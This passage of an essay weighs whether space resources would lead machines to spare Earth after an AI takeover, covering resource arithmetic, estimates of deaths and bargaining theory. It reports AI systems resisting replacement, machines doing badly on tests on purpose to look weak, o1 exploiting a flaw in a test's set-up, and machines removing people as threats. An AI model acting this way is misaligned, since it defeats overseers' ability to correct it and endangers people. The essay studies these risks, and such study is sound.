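Almost all of this concerns software. Amodei's five principles include nothing about mines, factories or the share of its own parts that an industry may make. On the fast timeline, where AI solves dexterity and plans the factories, slower progress in software would delay a robot industry considerably. On the slow timeline it would matter much less, because most of the wait comes from hardware and construction. The industry itself would need separate rules, such as a requirement that machines sent to the Moon depend on parts from Earth. Nobody has yet funded Metzger's lunar programme, so its designers could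 still adopt such a rule without rebuilding anything.

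## Would the riches of the Solar System lead machines to leave Earth alone?

Rules for a lunar industry would help only if people adopted them before the machines escaped. Some writers think people would be fairly safe even without rules, because machines that could go anywhere would find almost everything they wanted in space. If they are right, the takeover claim does not meet the use condition.

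### The case that machines would leave

Jürgen Schmidhuber told an AI summit that most resources lie outside "our thin film of biosphere", according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017). He noted that Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and he expected AIs to start spreading through the galaxy this century. In an interview quoted by Axios, he said they would "march out to where the resources are".

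Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports his prediction that trillions of self-replicating factories will occupy the asteroid belt by 2050. The belt has enough material, since a trillion factories of 100 tonnes each would use only about 0.004 percent of it. Time is the problem, because growing from one factory to a trillion takes 40 doublings. Even if the first factory started work in January 2027, the number would have to double every seven months.

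Even if Schmidhuber is right about where most machines will go, they could still ruin Earth. If they captured all the Sun's light, Earth would be dark, even though less than a billionth of their energy would come from the light that now reaches it.

The physicist Frank Tipler is more optimistic. In *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015), he predicts that AIs will leave Earth and "never look back", because people can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs can live anywhere. He compares Earth to the East African Rift Valley, which almost all our ancestors left, though millions of people live there today. He also suggests that AIs may take the Moon or Mars apart. He expects AIs to be peaceful towards people partly because surviving in space will require a scientific outlook, but that reason concerns their character and has little to do with the riches of space.

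*The Limits to AIs*, an essay by the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi and the AI model Claude, gives a more detailed argument. It begins with a 1934 experiment in which the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of single-celled animal in one flask with the same food, and one species died out. Bardi infers that people and AIs cannot share a limited resource forever, and he thinks they already compete for land, which can hold either crops or solar panels. But trees, for example, do not replace grass everywhere, because they cannot grow above a certain height on a mountain, called the treeline.

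Bardi expects a similar boundary between people and machines. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Space is better for panels than any desert, because a panel near Earth's orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre continuously, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. AIs would therefore put most of their panels in space.

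The comparison with trees fails because solar panels still work in cloudy places, though less well. If a panel in the desert takes one year to generate the energy used to make it, one that gets half as much light takes two years, and might then run for another 20. Bardi admits that machines could cover cloudy regions too, but thinks a shortage of minerals would lead them to put their panels where the light is best. Yet he also expects them to find vast mineral supplies in space, which would make panels easier to make and give the machines less reason to avoid cloudy regions.

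The machines in his future also would not leave Earth alone. They might keep part of the tropics, and they would mine any ore that people had not already extracted. A smaller human population would live at a lower level of technology, partly by recycling the ruins of the previous civilisation.

Metzger offers better support for the idea that machines could manage without Earth. He writes that the Moon and the asteroids near Earth contain all the raw materials an industry needs. Lunar ice contains hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen, and lunar soil contains silicon, metals and calcium. He would eventually move most of the industry to the asteroid belt because more of the inner Solar System's accessible resources are there. However, he is describing an industry that people start in space, not one that grows up on Earth.

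### Plenty of energy, less rock

Sunlight is far more abundant in space than on Earth, but rock and metal are not. Earth contains about half the mass of the four inner planets, while the whole asteroid belt has only about 0.04 percent of Earth's mass:

| Source | Mass compared with Earth | Least energy to lift 1 kg away |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 100% | 63 million joules |
| Venus | 82% | 54 million joules |
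| Mars | 11% | 13 million joules |
| Mercury | 5.5% | 9 million joules |
| Moon | 1.2% | 2.8 million joules |
| Asteroid belt | 0.04% | 0.13 million joules or less |

The right-hand column is half the square of the escape velocity, the speed an object needs to escape a body's gravity. Escape velocity is 11.2 kilometres a second for Earth and 2.4 for the Moon, so the minimum energy needed to launch a kilogram from Earth is about 22 times that needed from the Moon. Rockets use much more than this minimum.

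This difference protects Earth while energy is scarce. It would make little sense for a young industry in space to bring iron up from Earth if it could get iron from an asteroid. But a square metre of solar panel in space that turns 20 percent of sunlight into electricity generates 63 million joules in less than three days. The more energy machines have, the less Earth's gravity deters them. If they captured the Sun's entire output, they would collect enough energy in about a week to take the whole Earth apart.

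Whether machines would run short of rock elsewhere depends on how fast their extraction grows. People now extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of materials a year. At that rate the asteroid belt would last about 24 million years, but if extraction doubled every year, it would last less than 25 years. Earth has 2,500 times as much material as the belt, but at that rate of growth it would last only about 11 years longer.

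Machines could capture all the Sun's light without using any of Earth's rock by building a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete swarm would have an area of about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. If machines built it from the asteroid belt alone, each square metre could weigh only about 8 grams, a tenth as much as office paper. Mercury would supply more than a kilogram per square metre. Machines that wanted as much matter as possible, rather than only energy, would still eventually have a reason to take Earth's rock.

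*On Eating the Sun* points to a larger source of matter, the Sun, which contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. But only about 1.5 percent of the Sun consists of elements heavier than hydrogen and helium, and lifting a kilogram off it takes about 3,000 times as much energy as lifting one off Earth. Machines that needed silicon or iron would use much less energy getting them from Earth.

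The size of the Solar System is therefore a reason to expect most machines to leave, but Earth could still suffer for four reasons. Machines would probably start here. If they always wanted more, they would take Earth's resources too, however little those added. A Dyson swarm could harm Earth as a side effect, and machines might remove people because people were a threat.

### Starting on Earth

A robot industry uses the resources it can reach, and at first almost all of those are on Earth. In the full-speed version of Metzger and colleagues' lunar programme, described earlier, the industry has 40,000 tonnes of machines after about 12 years. The world's steelworks make that much steel in about 11 minutes. The lunar industry would need about 19 more doublings to use as much energy as humanity does now. An industry on Earth that started at humanity's current energy use would reach the waste-heat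 limit after six doublings.

Living things are another nearby source of energy. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, recalls that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. He says he hasn't checked this figure for years, but it is about right for land. All living matter holds less energy than Earth receives from the Sun in a day and a half. It would be almost worthless to machines that had covered the planet with solar panels, but an industry that used as much energy as humanity does today could run on it for more than 30 years.

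Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that the by-products of rapid industrialisation are a much more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. He is probably right, because the heat, mines and panels of an industry on Earth could make the planet uninhabitable years before that industry captured a noticeable share of the Sun's light.

The riches of space could even lead machines to do more harm to Earth. They might have a reason to keep the planet in working order if they had nowhere else to go, but machines bound for the asteroids could use it merely as a launch site. They might double their industry on Earth once more, whatever the damage, so that they could send twice as many machines into space.

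### The billionaire and the $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist quoted earlier on copying errors, attacks the argument from abundance in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute publishes. He compares the Sun's output to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman then worth $170 billion. Earth's share of the sunlight corresponds to

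$170,000,000,000 × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77

Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it, because his decision depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

Some readers objected that Arnault does give large sums to charity, for instance to rebuild Notre-Dame. This fits Yudkowsky's point, because Arnault gives to causes he cares about. Another reader made the better objection that people would be asking to keep something they already had, rather than asking for a gift. Most billionaires would probably agree not to take a poor man's last $77. But they would agree because they care at least a little about other people or about property, and Yudkowsky is discussing machines that care about neither.

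He adds that if machines did care about people, the Solar System would not need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The comparison assumes that machines always have a use for more energy, so it doesn't apply to machines with goals that can be fully satisfied. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would stop at building machines like that. He writes that if an AI escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, its maker would consider it a failure and build another.

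Yudkowsky also points to the behaviour of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a hacking test. The program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the set-up of the test, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the answer. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training on hard problems produces persistence. He is right about that, and the Hugging Face break-in is a stronger example. But o1 did not collect more computers after it had the answer, and persistence in reaching a goal does not imply that no amount of resources can satisfy that goal.

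Yudkowsky therefore needs another argument. He expects training to give machines a jumble of perhaps a hundred wants, at least one of which they could always satisfy a little better with more energy. If each want had a 3 percent chance of being open-ended, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was open-ended would be

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95 percent. The 3 percent is only an illustration, but it shows how a machine with mostly modest wants could still have a use for Earth's sunlight.

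### Would trade protect people?

People might hope to trade their labor to machines in exchange for sunlight. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the principle assumes each side keeps its land and survives. It shows that trading can be better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking the other side's land.

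Machines might gain far more from cropland by covering it with solar panels than by leaving it to feed people. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. At 40 watts per square metre, the output of a sunny site, panels on that land would generate 80,000 watts, enough to run dozens of today's most powerful AI chips. To be worth that land to machines, a person would have to do work they valued more than whatever those chips could do. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI could also turn the matter in a human body into a better trading partner than the human was. Soares and Yudkowsky both mention horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them.

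Trade offers people more protection before full closure. After that, it would protect them only if they had something machines couldn't easily produce. Bardi suggests that living cells might remain the best source of some organic compounds, which would give AIs a reason to keep the climate stable. That might protect some forests or fermentation tanks, but it is a weak reason to keep eight billion people alive.

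### Living beside a Dyson swarm

Machines could harm Earth without touching it. Soares expects life on Earth to freeze if an AI encloses the Sun with solar collectors, but the effect depends on where the collectors are and what happens to their waste heat.

If the swarm lies between Earth and the Sun, it blocks the sunlight but must eventually release nearly all the energy as heat. If it radiates that heat evenly in all directions, Earth receives about as much energy as before, but as infrared. Earth would not necessarily freeze, but crops and forests would die because plants cannot grow on infrared. Earth would freeze if the machines directed their heat elsewhere or used the energy to send probes out of the Solar System.

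A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but it could overheat the planet. A complete swarm in the asteroid belt, 2.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, would add about 190 watts of heat to every square metre of Earth's surface if it radiated equally from its inner and outer faces. Earth now absorbs an average of about 240 watts per square metre. By the fourth-power rule used for the waste-heat limit, Earth's average temperature would rise from 15 °C to about 60 °C.

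Machines would therefore have to do more than ignore Earth to keep it habitable. They would have to leave a gap in an inner swarm for sunlight to reach Earth, or keep the heat from an outer swarm away from it. Both are simple compared with enclosing a star, but machines indifferent to people would have no reason to do either.

### People as a threat

Machines might also attack people for a reason unrelated to resources. Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the first to get rid of people than to watch all of them forever.

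Christiano finds this plausible for a weak AI system, which might be unable to defend itself in any other way. But he thinks a very powerful one could make itself almost perfectly safe from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman, another researcher, says that several superintelligent guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the people alive. Machines might not even need guards, because people can't build advanced AI without advanced chips, so controlling a small number of chip factories could remove most of the threat.

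The danger is therefore greatest during the takeover, when machines can attack humans but are still vulnerable to them. Resources in space do little to reduce this danger, because machines cannot use most of them until later.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

How much the machines would lose depends on what they spare:

| What the machines give up | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
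| 100 watts for each of 8 billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The energy people use today | 2 × 10¹³ W | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All the light through a gap in an inner swarm | 5 × 10²¹ W | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last figure is about 30,000 times the one above it because the Sun is much wider than Earth. If the collectors orbit at Mercury's distance, the gap must be about 860,000 kilometres across for everyone on the sunlit side of Earth to see the whole Sun. Most of the light passing through the gap misses Earth, and machines could catch it with more collectors farther out. Without those extra collectors, they would still lose only about one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light.

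Delay could cost more than the light. If sparing Earth postponed a complete swarm by one month, the machines would lose a month of the Sun's entire output. Earth takes about 185 million years to receive that much sunlight:

(1/12 year) ÷ (4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 185 million years

Machines that want to spread to other galaxies would also be able to settle fewer of them if they delayed, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

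Sparing Earth would slow the machines down because they would have to limit their heat, leave farmland uncovered and perhaps launch fewer rockets. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth liveable would delay them by something more like a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), expects a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year. He thinks the machines would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

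A month may be too low an estimate of the delay if the machines' industry doubles only once a year. If protecting Earth left them with half as much industry when they began to expand into space, they would be a year behind. That is still a very small loss for machines that plan for billions of years.

It is a large loss to machines in a hurry. While an industry is still growing exponentially, a delay of d leaves it smaller at every later date by the fraction

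1 − 2^(−d/T)

where T is the doubling time. With a doubling time of one year, a month's delay makes the industry about 6 percent smaller, and a year's delay makes it half the size. A patient machine without rivals can ignore this, because it will reach the same stars slightly later. A machine racing against others might lose its share of space for good.

### Would a little concern be enough?

Suppose a machine cares enough about people to give up a fraction v of everything it could otherwise have, and sparing Earth would cost it a fraction c. It spares Earth if

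v > c

If Earth were all the machines could ever have, c would be close to 1, and they would have to care about people more than almost anything else to spare it. The resources of space might reduce c to a billionth. Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't help if v is zero. But if machines care even slightly, that abundance could be enough for them to leave Earth habitable.

Christiano thinks slight concern is quite likely. People spend money on things that matter little to them, such as protecting distant wildlife or respecting gods they don't believe in. A trillionth of the world's income is only about $100 a year. He expects the preferences of AI systems to be messy too, so they might include some concern for the civilisation that built them. The arithmetic behind Yudkowsky's jumble of wants supports Christiano equally well. If each of a hundred wants had a 3 percent chance of including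 some concern for people, the chance that at least one did would also be 95 percent.

Soares answers that an AI would have to care about people in the right way. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people, but it might prefer a version of humanity redesigned to its own taste, just as people who protect nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals. He also thinks that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

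This objection is serious, but it doesn't make survival nearly impossible. An AI that wanted living people to get what they asked for would probably do them much less harm than one that wanted as many smiling faces as possible, and nobody knows which kind of concern training is more likely to produce. The concern could also be hostile. Christiano notes that when sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources, even a very weak wish to see them dead would be enough to make it kill them.

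Greenblatt describes three cases in which machines that cared slightly about people would still fail to protect them. The machines might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered greatly to them. They might be competing so fiercely that none could risk slowing down. Or they might never get around to protecting people, just as people and organisations often neglect things that would take little effort but matter little to them.

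Machines that cared slightly about people might also save them without preserving Earth. Greenblatt thinks machines could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as computer programs. He estimates that keeping people only as programs might use about a trillionth of the machines' resources, a thousandth of his upper estimate for preserving Earth.

Machines with no concern for people might still keep them alive for trade. They might one day meet aliens, for example, who valued humanity and would give something in exchange for living people. Christiano adds that a civilisation that kept control of its own AI could run simulations in which other AIs falsely believed they had taken over, and reward those that treated people well. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people in case it was.

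In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares rejects the idea that clever machines would leave humanity a few stars for reasons of this sort. He argues that a machine might store scans of human brains in case aliens would buy them, but it could do that after killing everyone, and any rescue would depend on the aliens' kindness. He does not rule out a small future for people on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he is far more certain about the overall danger. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he answered yes, if developers built it with anything like present methods.

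### Estimates of the death toll

Greenblatt has tried to put numbers on all this. If misaligned AI systems took over, he estimates that about half of all people would die on average, and that the chance of extinction within 300 years would be about 25 percent. He divides the danger by cause:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance, including extinction, that a large share of people die |
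| Machines that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

He thinks that in the 75 percent of cases without extinction, about 35 percent of people would die, so the average share of people killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half. These figures apply only if a takeover happens, and they do not say how likely one is. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

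Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on whether machines would have a slight reason to keep people alive, and hardly at all on the size of the Solar System itself. He thinks that if machines had all the power and no such reason, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he gives an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a slight reason, either their own concern or payment from someone else, and an 80 percent chance that a slight reason would be enough. Together these give a 68 percent chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 15 percent instead of 85 lowers the chance of survival for this reason from 68 percent to 12.

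Neither number is based on measurements of real machines. Developers could test a small part of the question now by giving AI agents a task they could finish slightly faster by harming a bystander whom their instructions didn't mention. If agents regularly accepted a 1 percent delay to avoid the harm, that would be modest evidence for Greenblatt's view. They might still behave differently when nobody could check, or when a rival was 1 percent behind.

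## Does an abundance of resources reduce conflict?

Before any takeover, people might still be able to stop the machines, and both sides would have to choose between fighting and making a deal. Abundant resources would not necessarily make a deal easier. Metzger and colleagues worry that human demand is nearing the planet's limits, and they point to a Solar System with billions of times more resources. But the best-known theory of why rational sides go to war does not include scarcity among its causes, and it implies that great future riches can make war more likely today.

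### Why two sides fight when a deal would be better

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle of why wars happen even though they are costly. Two sides that agree on how a war would probably end could both do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. In his example, two sides have to divide $100. Either can start a fight for the whole sum, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each side (0.5 × $100 − $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

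Rational sides may still miss such a deal because of hidden information. Each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to bluff. If both were certain of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia underestimated Japan's forces. Japan could not correct the mistake just by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it. Explaining Japan's plans would have made them less likely to work.

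They may also face a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war but at least one would later have a reason to break it. This often happens when one side is growing stronger.

Fearon is less convinced by a third explanation, that some things cannot be divided. Two princes cannot both sit on one throne, but the loser can accept compensation, or the two sides can draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out building contracts. Abundance does help in such cases. People and machines might want Earth at different temperatures, and a compromise won't work if wheat dies at the temperature in between. But machines might accept the asteroid belt as compensation for leaving Earth cool, provided each side trusted the other to keep the deal.

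A larger prize can make hidden information more dangerous. Suppose each side in Fearon's example slightly overrates its chance of winning, putting it at 53 percent. With $100 at stake, each expects $33 from a fight, so they can still agree. With $1,000 at stake and the same $20 cost, each expects $510, so no deal can satisfy both. A larger prize has this effect only if it grows faster than the cost of fighting. If the cost also rose tenfold, each side would expect $330 and a deal would again be possible.

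### When most of the prize lies in the future

Suppose people and machines have one unit of resources between them today and will have G units tomorrow. If people fight now, they have a 60 percent chance of winning everything in both periods, and the war costs them 0.2 units. War now is worth

0.6 × (1 + G) − 0.2

If people wait, machines will become so strong that they need leave people only 5 percent of G. To prevent a war, the most machines can hand over today is everything there is today, so peace is worth at most

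1 + 0.05 × G

When tomorrow's resources are the same as today's, war is worth 1.0 and peace up to 1.05, so people should accept the offer. When tomorrow's resources are ten times as large, war is worth 6.4 and peace at most 1.5. War becomes the better choice once tomorrow's resources are more than about 1.1 times today's.

The machines would prefer a deal too. If they gave people everything today and 55 percent of tomorrow's ten units, people would get 6.5 units. The machines would keep 4.5, slightly more than the 4.4 they could expect from a war before subtracting their losses. But people know today that nobody could make the machines keep the promise tomorrow.

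The danger comes from growth in resources rather than their total amount. Suppose war destroys a fifth of all resources, so more is lost when there is more to fight over. If there are ten units today and ten tomorrow, war is worth 9.6 to people and peace up to 10.5, so they should still choose peace. If there is one unit today and ten tomorrow, war is worth about 5.3 and peace at most 1.5, so they should choose war. An asteroid belt that people and machines already shared would therefore be much less dangerous than one that machines were about to reach.

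Fearon's own model covers a dispute that goes on indefinitely. The declining side attacks if

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the cost of war to the declining side, and δ is how much that side values next year's resources compared with this year's. Suppose the machines' chance of winning is about to rise from 40 to 90 percent. If people value next year half as much as this year, they attack only if war costs them less than a fifth of a year's resources. If they value it 90 percent as much, they attack even if war costs them a full year's resources. So although patience makes it easier for machines to spare Earth, it also gives people more reason to attack before their chance of winning falls.

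### When each side can have enough

The result changes if each side wants at most one unit in each period. People then gain nothing from the other nine units, however long they would have had them:

| Resources tomorrow | War now, unlimited wants | Peace at best, unlimited wants | War now, limited wants | Peace at best, limited wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| 10 units | 6.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
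| 20 units | 12.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Abundance makes peace more attractive to people whose wants are limited. When there are 20 units of resources, the 5 percent left to them is one unit, which is all they want. But if their wants have no limit, the same growth in resources makes war far more attractive.

Limited wants do not fully protect against conflict. If machines were going to leave people nothing tomorrow, peace would be worth at most 1.0, the same as war, and any chance of winning above 60 percent would be enough reason to attack. The example also assumes that a unit today is worth as much as a unit tomorrow, but people who expected to starve tomorrow would not consider a feast today fair compensation.

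Machines with goals that can be fully satisfied would help more, because they would have no use for nine of tomorrow's ten units and could leave them to people. But people would have to believe today that the machines' goals were limited. A machine with unlimited wants would have good reason to claim modest ones, so the problem of hidden information would arise again.

### Bargaining between people and AI

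Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that hidden information and commitment problems would both be unusually severe between people and AI. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of winning a war from its test scores, and there has never been a war between people and AI to learn from. Biological weapons might not affect machines. Some people may be so sure that AI will always obey that they rate their own chance of winning at 100 percent and see nothing to negotiate.

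Machines that are gaining power would also have a reason to look weak. In the example with ten units tomorrow, the machines gain a lot if they avoid a war today, so they would benefit from doing badly on tests of military skill. People who understood this could not take a poor score as reassurance.

Some deals would themselves shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI system in every later negotiation, while giving up the switch would weaken people. Goldstein expects compromise on such questions to be especially difficult, and the same applies to how far AI systems may improve themselves. Fearon describes a human case from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more. The two countries then fought a war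 that both clearly wanted to avoid.

Once a war began, people and machines might find it hard to limit. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore has reason to hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies have often settled on obvious limits, such as a coastline or a rule against using gas. But AI systems may have no civilians, cities or coastline, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

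Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Space would provide a clearer border, with people on Earth and machines beyond the atmosphere. This may be the best argument that the Solar System could help keep the peace, and it depends on distance rather than abundant resources. But machines in space would not depend on the power stations and suppliers that people control, so they might also grow stronger faster.

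Slower growth in AI capabilities would help, because rational sides may be able to keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually. Goldstein recommends a cap on this growth. The rising side can also give away some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did by letting rivals gain matching territory. A robot industry that depended on people for a bulky "vitamin" would have a similar effect. But a token safeguard would not be enough. With ten units tomorrow, peace is as good as war for people only if they are confident of getting at least 54 percent of the units, close to their 60 percent chance of winning a war today.

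None of this applies to machines vastly stronger than people. Goldstein leaves them out of his analysis because they wouldn't bargain with people, just as people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.

### Would legal rights for AI help?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a legal remedy. At present an AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, for example, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. A system that foresaw this would have a reason to resist, and the state would take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein conclude that each side would do best to disable the other, even though both would be better off at peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one AI companies face over slowing down.

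Threatening to punish an AI system would do little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would not solve the problem either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more capable. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI system might, for example, supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Courts could enforce billions of small contracts like this, and a side that attacked would lose all the future gains from trade. They could not enforce a single contract in which people and AI promised not to destroy each other, because a breach would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

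Those gains would have to be very large. In the example with ten units tomorrow, trade would have to give people an extra 4.9 units, nearly half of everything available tomorrow, to make peace as good as war for them. It would also have to benefit the machines enough that they kept trading after they had become stronger. Salib and Goldstein argue, partly from comparative advantage, that people could stay useful for longer than most observers expect. But trade would protect people much less after full closure, when their land could be worth more to machines than their work.

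Repeated dealings do not always keep the peace either. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live side by side, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal, because the victim will be dead. In the same way, trade can restrain machines only as long as no single attack could wipe people out.

Property rights might also speed up the shift in power by letting AI systems legally buy mines, power plants and robot factories. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AI systems could use their rights to grow stronger, but think this danger is smaller than it looks. They add that fines and other penalties can deter an AI system that has property to lose. This is a good point about a system that still depends on courts and banks. A more cautious version of the proposal would let AI systems own money and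 computing time but not the means of building more machines.

### What past wars suggest

Some historical evidence suggests that a rival's growing strength can cause a war even when nobody is short of anything. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, which a side starts because it expects to be weaker later. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Still, Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

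Fearon also argues that a declining state may fight a preventive war because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He gives the 1991 war over Kuwait as an example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but the oil fields were worth fighting over because they were so rich that controlling them would have strengthened Iraq's bargaining position in every later dispute.

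But countries can settle even the ownership of huge territories with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Britain did not attack the United States when the American economy overtook its own in the nineteenth century. Countries that trade heavily with each other also seem less likely to fight, although this is partly because countries on bad terms trade less.

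These examples show that the mechanism is real, but not how often it leads to war. Fearon accepts that hidden information and the lack of an enforcer are always present in international politics, so they cannot by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. Applying the argument to machines adds more doubt. Rising powers of the past usually grew by a few percent a year, which left decades for adjustment, while a robot industry might double every year, which would make the commitment problem worse. But people can design machines, and so may be able to choose their goals, which no country has been able to do with a rival.

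### Countries competing for the same riches

The same reasoning applies to people who fight one another over a robot industry that obeys its owners. If one country's industry has a head start of d years and both industries double every T years, the leader's is larger by a factor of

2^(d/T)

If industry doubles every year, a country with a three-year head start will have eight times as much industry as its rival. If both expanded into the asteroid belt at that rate until they had filled it, the leader would hold 89 percent of the belt. If industry doubled only every ten years, the same head start would give the leader 55 percent. Because the early years would decide each country's share, a race for the belt could be bitter even though the belt has far more material than either country could use for decades.

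A country that saw a rival about to start such an industry might attack to prevent it. Similarly, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing a weapon that would have shifted the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to states and finds a significant risk that one will strike first, mainly because of commitment problems.

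The layout of an industry could also make it more tempting to attack. Metzger and colleagues suggest that one laboratory could house all the Moon's chip-making machines and supply every other site. That would save money, but whoever seized or destroyed the laboratory could stop everyone's growth. Several smaller laboratories under different owners would cost more but be much less attractive targets. Metzger and colleagues also expect different zones of the Solar System to specialise in different materials. This would give their owners a reason to trade, but the owner of a scarce material could gain a lot of power over the rest.

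Fast growth would leave leaders little time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races for resources in space among the major challenges of advanced AI, and describes a scenario in which the last century's technical progress happens in ten years. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

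*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends working out early how countries may claim resources in space, and notes that some agreements to share power are feasible only before it is clear which country will be ahead. One reason is that, until then, every country has some interest in protecting the loser, because it could be the loser itself. A country whose industry is already eight times as large as its rival's has much less to gain from an equal split.

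### The weapons that come with abundance

The political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further and argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would make human survival less likely. Kenneth Roy, a retired engineer, summarises the book's main arguments in a critical review for the website Centauri Dreams. A country able to fill Earth's orbit with power stations could also fill it with weapons, and one with unchallenged control of orbit could dictate to everyone on Earth. Machines that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also direct them towards it. Settlements with fragile air supplies might have to control their inhabitants closely, and they might go to war with one another or with Earth.

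Roy answers that people don't need space to destroy each other, since aircraft and cruise missiles can deliver nuclear weapons. He thinks countries will develop AI and other dangerous technologies whether or not people settle space, and that distant colonies might restrain a tyrannical world government. These replies weaken the case for staying on Earth, but they don't show that expansion is safe. As Roy admits, people who favour expansion still have to explain how to protect Earth from one person who controls an asteroid or a starship.

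His example of a "planet killer", a space shuttle travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, overstates the threat from a small ship. A 100-tonne object at that speed would carry about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ joules, or roughly the energy of 10,000 megatons of TNT. That is more than all the world's nuclear weapons combined, but thousands of times less than the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs. An asteroid is a more serious weapon, but someone would usually have to steer it for years, and a rival with similar machines could push it off course again.

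Energy makes these weapons possible, so a richer industry could build more of them. Fearon's theory leaves out this danger of abundance. The threat of greater destruction may deter both sides from starting a war, as nuclear weapons may have done, but any war would be much worse. Roy believes that settlers would have a strong reason to protect Earth, because their farms and life-support systems would need fresh plants, animals and microbes from it. Machines without people aboard would not have this reason to protect Earth.

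### Who may take what in space

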